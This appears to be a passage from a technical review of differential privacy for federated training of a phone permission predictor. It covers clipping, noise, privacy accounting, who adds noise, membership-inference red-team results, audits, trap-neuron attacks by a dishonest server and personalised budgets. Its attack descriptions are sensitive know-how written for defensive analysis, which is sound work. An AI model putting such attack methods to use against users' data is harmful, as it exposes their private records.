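One remedy is to limit how many records each user contributes. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that practitioners typically keep one random record per user, and that keeping K records takes K times as much noise for the same guarantee. Keeping one record per user would remove more than 99.8% of the predictor's training data.

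McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, faced the same problem with phone keyboards, where someone may type a sensitive phrase many times. They found that extending a record-level guarantee to a whole user would be impractical, so they treated all of a user's data as the privacy unit. Federated averaging suits this choice because each phone already condenses its owner's data into a single update.

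### Clipping and noise in each round

Their version of federated averaging changes how the phones and the server handle the updates.

1. The server includes each phone in the round with a fixed probability q, independently of the others, so the number taking part varies.
2. Each chosen phone trains the shared model on its own data and calculates the change in the weights.
3. If the change is longer than a set length C, the phone shrinks it to that length. With C = 1, for example, a change of (3, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
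4. The server adds up the clipped changes and divides by the expected number of participants, q × n, where n is the number of phones. One phone can therefore move this average by at most C / (q × n).
5. The server adds Gaussian noise to every weight in the average. Its standard deviation is that largest possible movement multiplied by z, the noise multiplier.
6. The server adds the noisy average to the shared model and records how much of the privacy budget the round has used.

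Dividing by the actual number of participants would be more natural, but it would let one phone affect the divisor too. McMahan and colleagues show that this would double both the limit on one phone's influence and the noise. In their tests, the fixed divisor trained the model just as well.

The phones in the permission system send their complete weights. They would have to send the change in weights instead, because clipping complete weights would shrink the model. Repeating refusals to balance the data would no longer weaken the guarantee, since clipping limits the phone's whole update, however many repeats it includes.

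A low value of C distorts many updates, while a high value requires more noise. Clipping probably also shrinks unusual users' updates the most, because they tend to be longer, so the predictor would learn less from these users.

### Adding up the cost of many rounds

Each round reveals a little more about the same users. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, give a simple way to keep track. A round with noise multiplier z costs ρ = 1 / (2z²), the costs of all rounds add up, and the total converts to

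ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

Suppose every phone takes part in all 100 rounds, with z = 6.9 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The total ρ is 100 / (2 × 6.9²) = 1.05, and ε is 1.05 + 2√(1.05 × 11.5), or about 8.

This conversion is slightly pessimistic. For Gaussian noise, μ is 1/z after one round and √T / z after T rounds, and the exact relationship is

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives the μ of 1.67 from the conversion table. After 100 rounds μ is 10/z, so a noise multiplier of 6.0 would be enough.

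Older methods of accounting can be off by much more. Erlingsson and colleagues analysed a single training run in several ways. Adding up the ε of every step gave 8,421, while a modern method gave 10, even though the model and its actual leakage were the same. A high ε can therefore mean that the noise was weak or that the analysis was crude.

All these totals assume that the attacker sees the shared model after every round, as the phones do, so the limit still holds if the attacker compares saved versions. Someone who sees only the finished model has less information, but the standard calculation does not lower the total to account for this.

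Selecting phones at random for each round can greatly reduce ε. With a million users, about 1,000 of them in each round and z = 1, McMahan and colleagues calculate an ε of 1.17 after one round and only 1.28 after 1,000 rounds. If everyone took part every time, ε would exceed 500 after 1,000 rounds. The reduction depends on the attacker not knowing who took part in which round. An operator that picks the phones itself does know, so the lower ε holds against outsiders and other users but not against the operator.

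Client selection can also give users different privacy guarantees. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (Lange, Borchardt and Rahm, 2025) lets users choose a privacy budget and selects those with stricter budgets less often. With a permission predictor, the people who most want privacy would probably choose the strictest budgets, so the model would learn least from the users it already predicts worst. Their choice of budget would also reveal something about their preferences to the server.

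### Who adds the noise

In the steps above, the server adds the noise, so it first sees each phone's clipped update without noise. This is called central differential privacy. It protects users from people who receive the model, but users have to trust the operator.

In local differential privacy, each phone adds enough noise to protect its own update before sending it, so its owner doesn't have to trust anyone else. But the sum of n updates then contains n independent noise terms, each with a standard deviation of zC. These partly cancel, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √n × zC, and dividing by n leaves zC/√n in the average. If a trusted server added noise once to the sum instead, the noise in the average would be only zC/n.

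Distributed differential privacy keeps the low noise of the central version but requires less trust in the server. Each of the n phones adds a small share of the noise, with a standard deviation of zC/√n, and secure aggregation hides everything except the sum. The combined noise in that sum has the full standard deviation of zC.

| Who adds the noise | Noise on each phone's update | Noise per weight in the average | Whom users have to trust |
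|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted server | None | zC/n | The server |
| Each phone alone | zC | zC/√n | Nobody else |
| The phones jointly, under secure aggregation | zC/√n | zC/n | The aggregation protocol and enough of the other phones |

The formulas assume that every phone takes part and the alternative to taking part is sending an update of zero. If the guarantee must also hide replacing one person's data with another's, the largest possible change doubles. The same noise then gives twice the μ, so anyone stating a budget should specify which definition it uses.

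Secure aggregation works with whole numbers that wrap around, as in the earlier example with masks, so phones cannot add ordinary Gaussian noise. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) developed a version for whole numbers in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. Each phone clips and scales its update, then mixes the values so that no single one is very large. It rounds them at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise. Finally, it adds whole-number noise and passes the result to the aggregation protocol.

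The sum of many such noises does not exactly follow the intended distribution, but Kairouz and colleagues prove that the difference is tiny at realistic settings. In their experiments, 16 bits per value were enough to nearly match the accuracy achieved when a trusted server adds the noise. For a network of 5,500 weights, each phone would send about 11 kilobytes per round.

The joint method's protection depends on the other phones adding their noise. If a fifth of them drop out or add none, the total noise falls by about 11%, which would raise an ε of 8 to about 9.2. A dishonest operator could weaken the protection far more by grouping one real phone with 92 fake ones that add no noise. Only the real phone's own share would remain, and μ would rise from 1.67 to about 16. Kairouz and colleagues also warn against having all phones generate the same noise from a shared secret, because any one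 participant could then remove it.

Whether the limit covers active attackers also depends on who adds the noise. Gomes and colleagues doubted that differential privacy would stop a server that plants trap neurons. They are right if the server adds the noise, because it can read the updates first. But the limit holds for any model the server sends, including a rigged one, if the phones clip their updates and add enough noise themselves. With a weak privacy budget, such an attacker could still infer a good deal.

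### Ninety-three phones or ten thousand

Whether the permission predictor could learn anything under this noise depends mainly on the number of phones. The network in this example has 53 input columns, as in the tests by Gomes and colleagues, and the original hidden layer of 100 neurons. It therefore has 5,501 parameters: 53 × 100 weights and 100 biases for the hidden layer, plus 100 weights and one bias for the output.

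As before, every phone takes part in all 100 rounds, with ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ and z = 6.9. The noise on each weight in the average has a standard deviation of 6.9C/n. Because the noise is independent across the 5,501 weights, the length of the whole noise vector is about √5,501 × 6.9C/n, or 512C/n.

The average of the clipped updates can be at most C long, and it reaches that length only if every update has length C and they all point in the same direction. The next table gives the length of the noise divided by this largest possible signal. C cancels out, so clipping harder does not improve these ratios.

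| Phones | Noise from a trusted server or from the phones jointly | Noise from each phone alone |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 5.5 times the largest signal | 53 times |
| 1,000 | 0.5 times | 16 times |
| 10,000 | 0.05 times | 5 times |
| 100 million | 0.000005 times | 0.05 times |

The noise would be more than five times as long as even the best possible update with 93 phones, and a twentieth as long with 10,000. If each phone added its noise separately, it would take 100 million phones to reach that lower ratio. Using the exact noise multiplier of 6.0 would lower all the ratios by about 13%, which changes none of these comparisons.

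Real updates give a weaker signal because users disagree. If all the updates pointed in unrelated directions, their average would be C/√n long. The noise would then be 53 times the signal with 93 phones and five times the signal with 10,000. Updates based on permission decisions should fall somewhere between full agreement and unrelated directions, since most people let maps apps see their location but differ on many other requests.

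Training over many rounds helps because noise partly cancels while a consistent signal builds up. Over 100 rounds, the total noise grows by a factor of 10, while a signal that always points the same way grows by a factor of 100. This would lower the noise-to-signal ratio for 93 phones from 5.5 to 0.55. Actual training would benefit less, because updates shrink and change direction as the model improves. Using fewer rounds would not improve the best-case ratio, because the smaller number of updates would exactly offset the lower noise per round.

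A smaller model would need less noise in total. A logistic regression with the same 53 inputs has only 54 weights, and with 93 phones the noise in each round would be about 0.55 times the largest signal. But such a model could not learn that location is acceptable for maps apps but not for fitness apps, unless the developers added an input for each combination.

These figures are for ε = 8, where the limit on attacks is weak. At ε = 1, the noise multiplier would be about 37, and the noise would be about 30 times the largest signal with 93 phones and 0.27 times with 10,000 phones. A large permission manager could therefore try for a strong guarantee, but a study the size of COP-MODE could not.

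### One budget for profiles and predictions

The permission system uses the same decisions twice, first to form the profiles and then to train the predictor. Protecting only the predictor would leave the clustering results as exposed as before, so both steps have to share one privacy budget, even though the predictor takes the profiles as input. *An Improved Private Mechanism for Small Databases* (2015) gives the basic rule that the ε values of such chained steps add up, as do their δ values.

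For Gaussian noise, adding the squares of μ gives a lower total:

μ_total = √(μ_clustering² + μ_training²)

If the developers keep the total μ at 1.67 and split its square evenly between the two steps, each step gets a μ of 1.18. On its own, that corresponds to an ε of about 5.3, so the basic rule would give a total of 10.6 instead of 8. The training now needs a noise multiplier of 8.5 instead of 6.0, which is 41% more. In the earlier private k-means example, one release of the COP-MODE profiles at this budget would still have an error of about 0.4 in cells that range from 0 to 1.

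Once the noisy profiles exist, a phone can compare them with its owner's decisions and choose the closest one without using any more of the privacy budget, as long as the choice stays on the phone. The server can also analyse the noisy results any number of times without using more of the budget.

Testing and tuning also use the privacy budget. In the system of Brandão and colleagues, phones report their test results to the server, and exact results are not differentially private at any ε. The researchers also chose the number of profiles by comparing predictors trained with different numbers of profiles. If a developer tried eight settings on real users' phones, with the same noise each time, μ for the training would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

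Privacy loss adds up in the same way when the model is retrained. Brandão and colleagues want future versions to update the profiles as people's preferences change. Twelve monthly updates on the same users' data, each with ε = 8, would together give a μ of 5.8 and an ε of about 41. To keep the whole year's total at ε = 8, each update would need about 3.5 times as much noise.

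## What differential privacy achieves and costs in practice

When the privacy budget is large, only experiments can show how well real attacks work. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited teams to attack federated models trained at three noise levels. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry with the best overall score for membership inference.

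### A red-team test at three noise levels

The models used 125,767 gene variants per plant to predict which of four seed-coat colours a soybean plant had. Each of four clients trained three models: one without noise, one with ε = 200 and one with ε = 10, all with δ = 10⁻⁵. The privacy unit was one plant's record. The attacker was the server, which could query every client's model, and one client helped it by revealing its own training records.

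The attack used seven classifiers, each of which estimated a record's probability of membership from a model's output for that record. A final classifier combined the seven estimates with the record's loss, using weights it learned from the colluding client's records.

In the competition, teams had to name the client, if any, that had trained on each of 73 records. Assigning the records at random would be right about 26% of the time. De Carvalho Bertoli also ran a stricter test on the colluding client's 13 members and 103 non-members, and separately simulated how the noise affects accuracy.

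| | No noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records assigned correctly, combined attack | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| Records assigned correctly, best of seven other attacks | 30% | 29% | 27% |
| Members found at a false positive rate of up to 1%, combined attack | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Members found at the same rate, loss alone | 12 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Accuracy of the model in the simulation | About 93% | 80% to 85% | 16% to 47% |

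At ε = 200, the attack based on loss alone failed, while the combined attack still found almost a third of the members. De Carvalho Bertoli argues that this happened because noise obscures the difference in loss between members and non-members, but the combined attack's seven classifiers divide the model's outputs in different ways and so make partly different mistakes.

The loss-only attack simplified LiRA by omitting shadow models, because the attacker had too few records to train any. Its failure doesn't show that full LiRA would fail. The combined attack's lead over the runner-up at ε = 200 was too small to be statistically significant with 73 records.

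A budget of 200 guarantees almost nothing, since it allows a factor of e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. Any protection the models had at that level was shown only for these attacks on these data. Some of it may not come from the noise, because the noise-free models used a different optimiser and a different method of normalising their layers.

With four possible answers, guessing is right about 25% of the time, so the last row of the table shows that the simulated models had learned little or nothing at ε = 10. A model that has learned nothing has nothing to leak, so the zeros in the last column are only weak evidence that noise can protect a *useful* model. The rows don't match exactly, because the attacked models came from a different and longer training run.

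Gene data are also an extreme case, with over a hundred thousand inputs and a few dozen records per client. The permission predictor has far fewer inputs and about 700 decisions per phone, so it should overfit less.

### What an audit can establish

Finding none of 13 members proves very little, because an attack that detects 20% of members would still miss all 13 about one time in 18. The privacy guarantee allows an even higher detection rate. With ordinary Gaussian noise, ε = 10 allows an attacker to find about 37% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, or roughly five of the 13.

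An attack can also fail because the attacker chose the wrong type of shadow model. Pêra and colleagues attacked a decision tree trained on a small table of liver patients. With decision trees as shadow models, the attack had an AUC of 35%, worse than guessing. With naive Bayes shadow models, it reached 65%. Some of that gap may be chance, but someone who tried only the first version could have concluded that the model was safe.

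Auditing uses attacks in a more disciplined way. The auditor attacks a model whose training data are known and calculates the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success. Rearranging the formal limit gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

At ε = 200, the combined attack found four of 13 members, with one false alarm among 103 non-members. The formula gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.308 / 0.0097), or about 3.5. But the samples are tiny. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 9% and the false positive rate as high as 5.3%, which lowers the bound to 0.5. The audit shows only that a model with a stated ε of 200 has a real ε of at least 0.5. Even this is slightly generous, because the attack's threshold came from the same records.

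A perfect attack on those 116 records would have raised the bound only to about 3.1. A perfect attack would need more than 80,000 non-members to demonstrate an ε of 10 with this formula. An audit of this size therefore can't confirm a stated budget and usually can't refute one.

Audits are better at catching mistakes. If the lower bound exceeds the stated ε, the proof, the software or the accounting is wrong. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits that use crafted inputs, which test a guarantee more tightly, from audits on ordinary records, which show how exposed real people are. For a permission predictor whose guarantee covers whole users, the crafted input would have to be a whole simulated phone, for example one whose owner refuses every permission that others allow. The auditor would train the model many times with and without that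 phone.

### Can a dishonest server get around the noise?

Gomes and colleagues call differential privacy ineffective against a server that plants trap neurons, though the guarantee is supposed to hold against any attacker. They did not test this on the COP-MODE models. For the case where the phones add the noise, they cite *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* by Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023), whose attack they extend.

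In those experiments, each client added noise to the features of every image before training on them. Using the known noise method and privacy budget, the server generated many noisy copies of the target image and tuned its trap neuron to respond to all of them. The privacy unit was one record, and ε ranged from 1 to 10. For a membership test on equal numbers of members and non-members, such a guarantee caps accuracy at e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

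| ε per record | Attack's success rate | Highest rate the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | At least 58% to 67%, depending on the data | 95% to 98% |
| 5 | At least 77% | 99.3% |
| 9 | About 99% | 99.99% |

These results are consistent with the guarantee, since the attack stayed below the cap throughout. They show that a budget of 5 or 9 per record allows an almost perfect attack, and that a server can carry one out with a well-designed method.

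Against a second noise method, called OME, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on two data sets and over 95% on the third, whatever the privacy budget. At ε = 1, the cap is 73%. A success rate of 90% requires an ε of at least 2.2, so the method as used cannot have delivered the ε of 1 it claimed. Its formula suggests why changing the budget made no difference. OME turns each record into a long string of bits, and the budget enters only as e^(ε / number of bits). With 512 features and one bit for each, raising ε from 1 to 10 changes that factor only from 1.002 to 1.020. The result works better as an audit that the noise method failed than as a sign of the attack's strength, which is how Nguyen and colleagues present it.

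They also argue that adding noise to the gradients would not help, because a server could repeat the attack over many rounds and average the noise away. They calculate that fewer than 100 rounds would be enough with ε = 8 in each round. But under the basic composition rule, 100 such rounds add up to ε = 800, and tighter accounting would still give about 200 or more. A privacy budget for the whole training run already accounts for this repetition.

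The earlier example of ε = 8 over 100 rounds shows this. Suppose the phones cap each update at a length of 1 and jointly add noise with a standard deviation of 6 to every weight. In one round, the trap's signal is then at most a sixth of the noise's standard deviation. If the server repeats the trap 100 times and averages the results, that standard deviation falls to 0.6 and the signal is at most 1.67 times as large, which matches the μ in the privacy guarantee. Planting more trap neurons doesn't raise this limit, because the cap applies to the whole update.

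Gomes and colleagues also object, correctly, that clipping does not change the gradient of a trap neuron that responds to a single record, because that gradient is already small. But the added noise still hides the signal. For example, a gradient of 0.01 is below the clipping threshold, but the noise is 600 times its size.

Noise does not stop an active server if the server adds it, if the budget per round or per record is large, or if the guarantee covers one record while the attacker wants to infer a habit that appears in hundreds. A small total budget that the phones enforce themselves does limit the attack. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, though, the models remained acceptably accurate only at ε of 5 or more, where the attack worked well, and budgets of 1 and 2 badly damaged them. Differential privacy is therefore not ineffective in general, though the word is fairly accurate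 for the settings people had tried.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that clients have too little data to choose a sensible privacy budget, so they usually take both the budget and the noise method from the server. A dishonest operator could therefore supply settings that give weak privacy protection.

The two papers also disagree about whether a rigged model can be detected. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the weights of a rigged model beside those of normal models and judged them indistinguishable, whereas the WADM check caught nearly every attack on the COP-MODE models. The results probably differ because WADM compares each neuron with its own version from the previous round, and a change in one neuron is easy to miss in a histogram of all the weights. Phones that keep the previous model can therefore use detection alongside noise.

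### Accuracy on a few hundred clients, and on millions of phones

Lange and colleagues measured the drawbacks of protecting all of a client's data, which is the right unit of protection when the client is a phone. They trained image classifiers for 420 rounds, with 30 clients in each round.

| Data | Clients | No noise | Weakest budget | Strictest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, grouped by writer | 3,383 | 97.0% | 95.1% (ε = 3) | 90.7% (ε = 1) |
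| House numbers, divided at random | 725 | 86.6% | 80.9% (ε = 30) | 76.5% (ε = 10) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, divided unevenly | 500 | 44.2% | 30.1% (ε = 30) | 16.8% (ε = 10) |

The models for house numbers and photographs did no better than guessing with the budgets of 1 to 3 that worked for the digits. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as in the number of clients, so the table can't isolate the effect of group size. Even so, the smallest group in the table could not support a strong guarantee, and COP-MODE's 93 people are fewer than a fifth of that group. The permission predictor's one advantage is that it is a small model.

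Phone companies can train on many more devices than researchers can. In 2022 Google announced that it had trained a Spanish next-word model for its Gboard keyboard with a differential privacy guarantee for each user's device. The total privacy loss was ρ = 0.81, in the units that Bun and Steinke introduced. Their formula converts this to an ε of about 6.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵, or 9.4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a δ better suited to a group of millions. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days with 6,500 phones in each round, and no phone could take part more than once in 24 hours. By 2023 Google had trained more than twenty keyboard models this way, with ρ between 0.2 and 2.

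That budget is close to the ε = 8 in the 93-phone example, but the noise has very different effects. One phone makes up 1/93 of the average in a COP-MODE round and 1/6,500 in a Gboard round, so the noise needed to hide a phone is about 70 times smaller in the Gboard round, relative to the average. Google's training also used 13 million updates in total, compared with the 9,300 that a hundred rounds with 93 phones would produce.

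Apple's best-known system collects statistics, such as which emoji people use most, and each phone adds noise before it sends anything. Apple's technical overview lists an ε of 4 for emoji with one contribution a day, and an ε of 8 for new words with two a day. Each ε covers only a single contribution, so the protection for a user is weaker than these numbers suggest. Thirty days of emoji reports add up to a worst-case ε of 120 for one user, unless the server cannot link the reports to one another. Users don't have to trust Apple to add the noise, but Apple needs an enormous number of users to get accurate statistics.

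No published permission predictor appears to use differential privacy. Morel and colleagues found none in the 41 papers they reviewed, and Gomes and colleagues, who trained newer models on the COP-MODE data, studied attack detection instead. Nobody has therefore measured how much accuracy a permission predictor would lose at any privacy budget. Judging from keyboard models, a company with millions of users could probably train one with a moderate privacy guarantee for each user.

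### Cheaper defences

Regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting, has little downside and sometimes helps a lot, as it did when Jebreel and Sánchez applied it to purchase data. It helped Pêra and colleagues less on simpler tabular data. Tuning and regularisation weakened the strongest attacks only slightly, and combining early stopping with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) considerably lowered their neural network's accuracy. They also warn that label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain, can make membership easier to infer. Trap neurons don't depend on overfitting, so none of these methods stops an active server.

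Shrinking the model is another defence. In Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2023), *Addressing Membership Inference Attack in Federated Learning with Model Compression*, ten clients trained image classifiers with between 30,000 and 1.6 million weights. Larger models were more accurate but leaked more, and clients with little data were the most exposed. Németh and colleagues propose giving clients smaller models made from randomly chosen parts of the server's model. The permission predictor could use this defence with little loss of accuracy, because a hidden layer of 50 neurons worked about as well as larger ones.

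An older approach keeps part of the network on the phone. Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021), in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, tested it on two sets of motion-sensor data, from 24 and 58 people. The phones shared the lower layers, which detect general patterns, and kept the upper layers, which adapt to the owner. Activity recognition became slightly more accurate. On the smaller data set, it reached 90% accuracy after 12 rounds, compared with 100 rounds for ordinary federated training. The server's accuracy at inferring a user's gender or whether they were overweight fell by 10% to 20%, and on the smaller data set its accuracy at inferring who had taken part was close to chance.

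Jourdan and colleagues conclude that this beats differential privacy, which protected users less and reduced accuracy by 6% to 10%. But for differential privacy they added noise of a fixed size to each update and stated no ε, so their comparison is weak evidence about a properly calibrated guarantee.

The method also fits the permission predictor badly. With a single hidden layer, the phone would keep the output neuron private and share the weights from the input columns, which reveal whether someone has medical apps and at which hours they answer requests. Keeping the input weights private would hide this information, but it would leave only about a hundred weights to share, and users would learn almost nothing from one another.

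*Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022) addresses a side effect of secure aggregation, which is that a server that sees only sums can't filter out sabotaged updates. In the proposed system, participants swap encrypted fragments of their updates and send the mixtures to the server, which can inspect them without knowing whose they are. A reputation system gives more trust to participants whose fragments prove sound. In experiments on four data sets, the system blocked privacy attacks by servers that follow the protocol. A server that plants a trap could still learn from a fragment with the changed neuron that somebody had the target record. Mixing also doesn't change the shared model, so it gives no protection against other phones.

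### Letting each user choose a budget

People differ in how much privacy they want, so it seems natural to let each person choose an ε. In tests by Lange and colleagues, 54% of clients had the strictest of three budgets, 37% the middle one and 9% the weakest, proportions based on a survey of internet users. Compared with giving everyone the strictest budget, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points when the data were evenly divided and 5.7 points when they were not.

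Part of that gain comes from a poor baseline. Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, compare personal budgets with a simpler rule that sets one threshold, leaves out everyone who wants more protection than that, and gives everyone else the same ε. If one person insists on an ε of 0.01 and the rest accept 1, it makes more sense to leave out that person's record than to add far more noise to the whole result. They prove that, for estimating an average, this rule's error is at most twice that of the best known personalised method when some of the data are public, and at most four times when there are two private budgets. The gap can grow with many different budgets, but in most practical cases it is modest.

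Their analysis assumes that a person's privacy budget is unrelated to their data, which is especially unlikely to hold for permission decisions. Suppose half the users choose a strict budget and allow 30% of requests, while the other half allow 90%. The true average is 60%, but a rule that leaves out the strict half would give an estimate of 90%. The predictor would then be used for strict users even though it was trained only on more permissive ones.

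One person's privacy choice can also affect another's risk. Methods like the one that Lange and colleagues adapted give stricter users a lower chance of selection but keep the expected number of participants fixed. If the average selection rate must be 30% and a fifth of users are at 10%, the others must be at 35%. If three fifths are at 10%, the others must be at 60%. The software adjusts the noise so that everyone still gets the ε and δ they chose. But those two numbers describe only one point on the curve of possible attacks, and the rest of the curve changes with other people's choices. Kaiser and colleagues show that participants can exploit this by coordinating their budgets, which made 62% of targeted people more vulnerable to membership inference without breaking anyone's formal guarantee. An operator could do the same with fake phones. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third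 number to the guarantee to cap this extra risk.

A person's choice of privacy budget (ε) also reveals information about them. Someone who picks the strictest budget probably belongs to the profile that denies most requests, and the server needs to know the budget to apply it. Cyffers and Ziani prove that if the budget has to stay as private as the data, everyone ends up with a guarantee of at most twice the strictest ε that anyone could choose, which defeats the purpose of offering a choice.

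The proof compares two data sets that differ only in Ana's record, using a third in which her record carries the strictest budget on offer, say 0.5. Moving from the first data set to the third can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, and so can moving from the third to the second. The total change is a factor of at most e¹, so Ana has an ε of 1 even if she asked for 8, and the model needs as much noise as an ε of 1 requires. To keep these preferences private, a permission manager would do better to set one budget for all its users.
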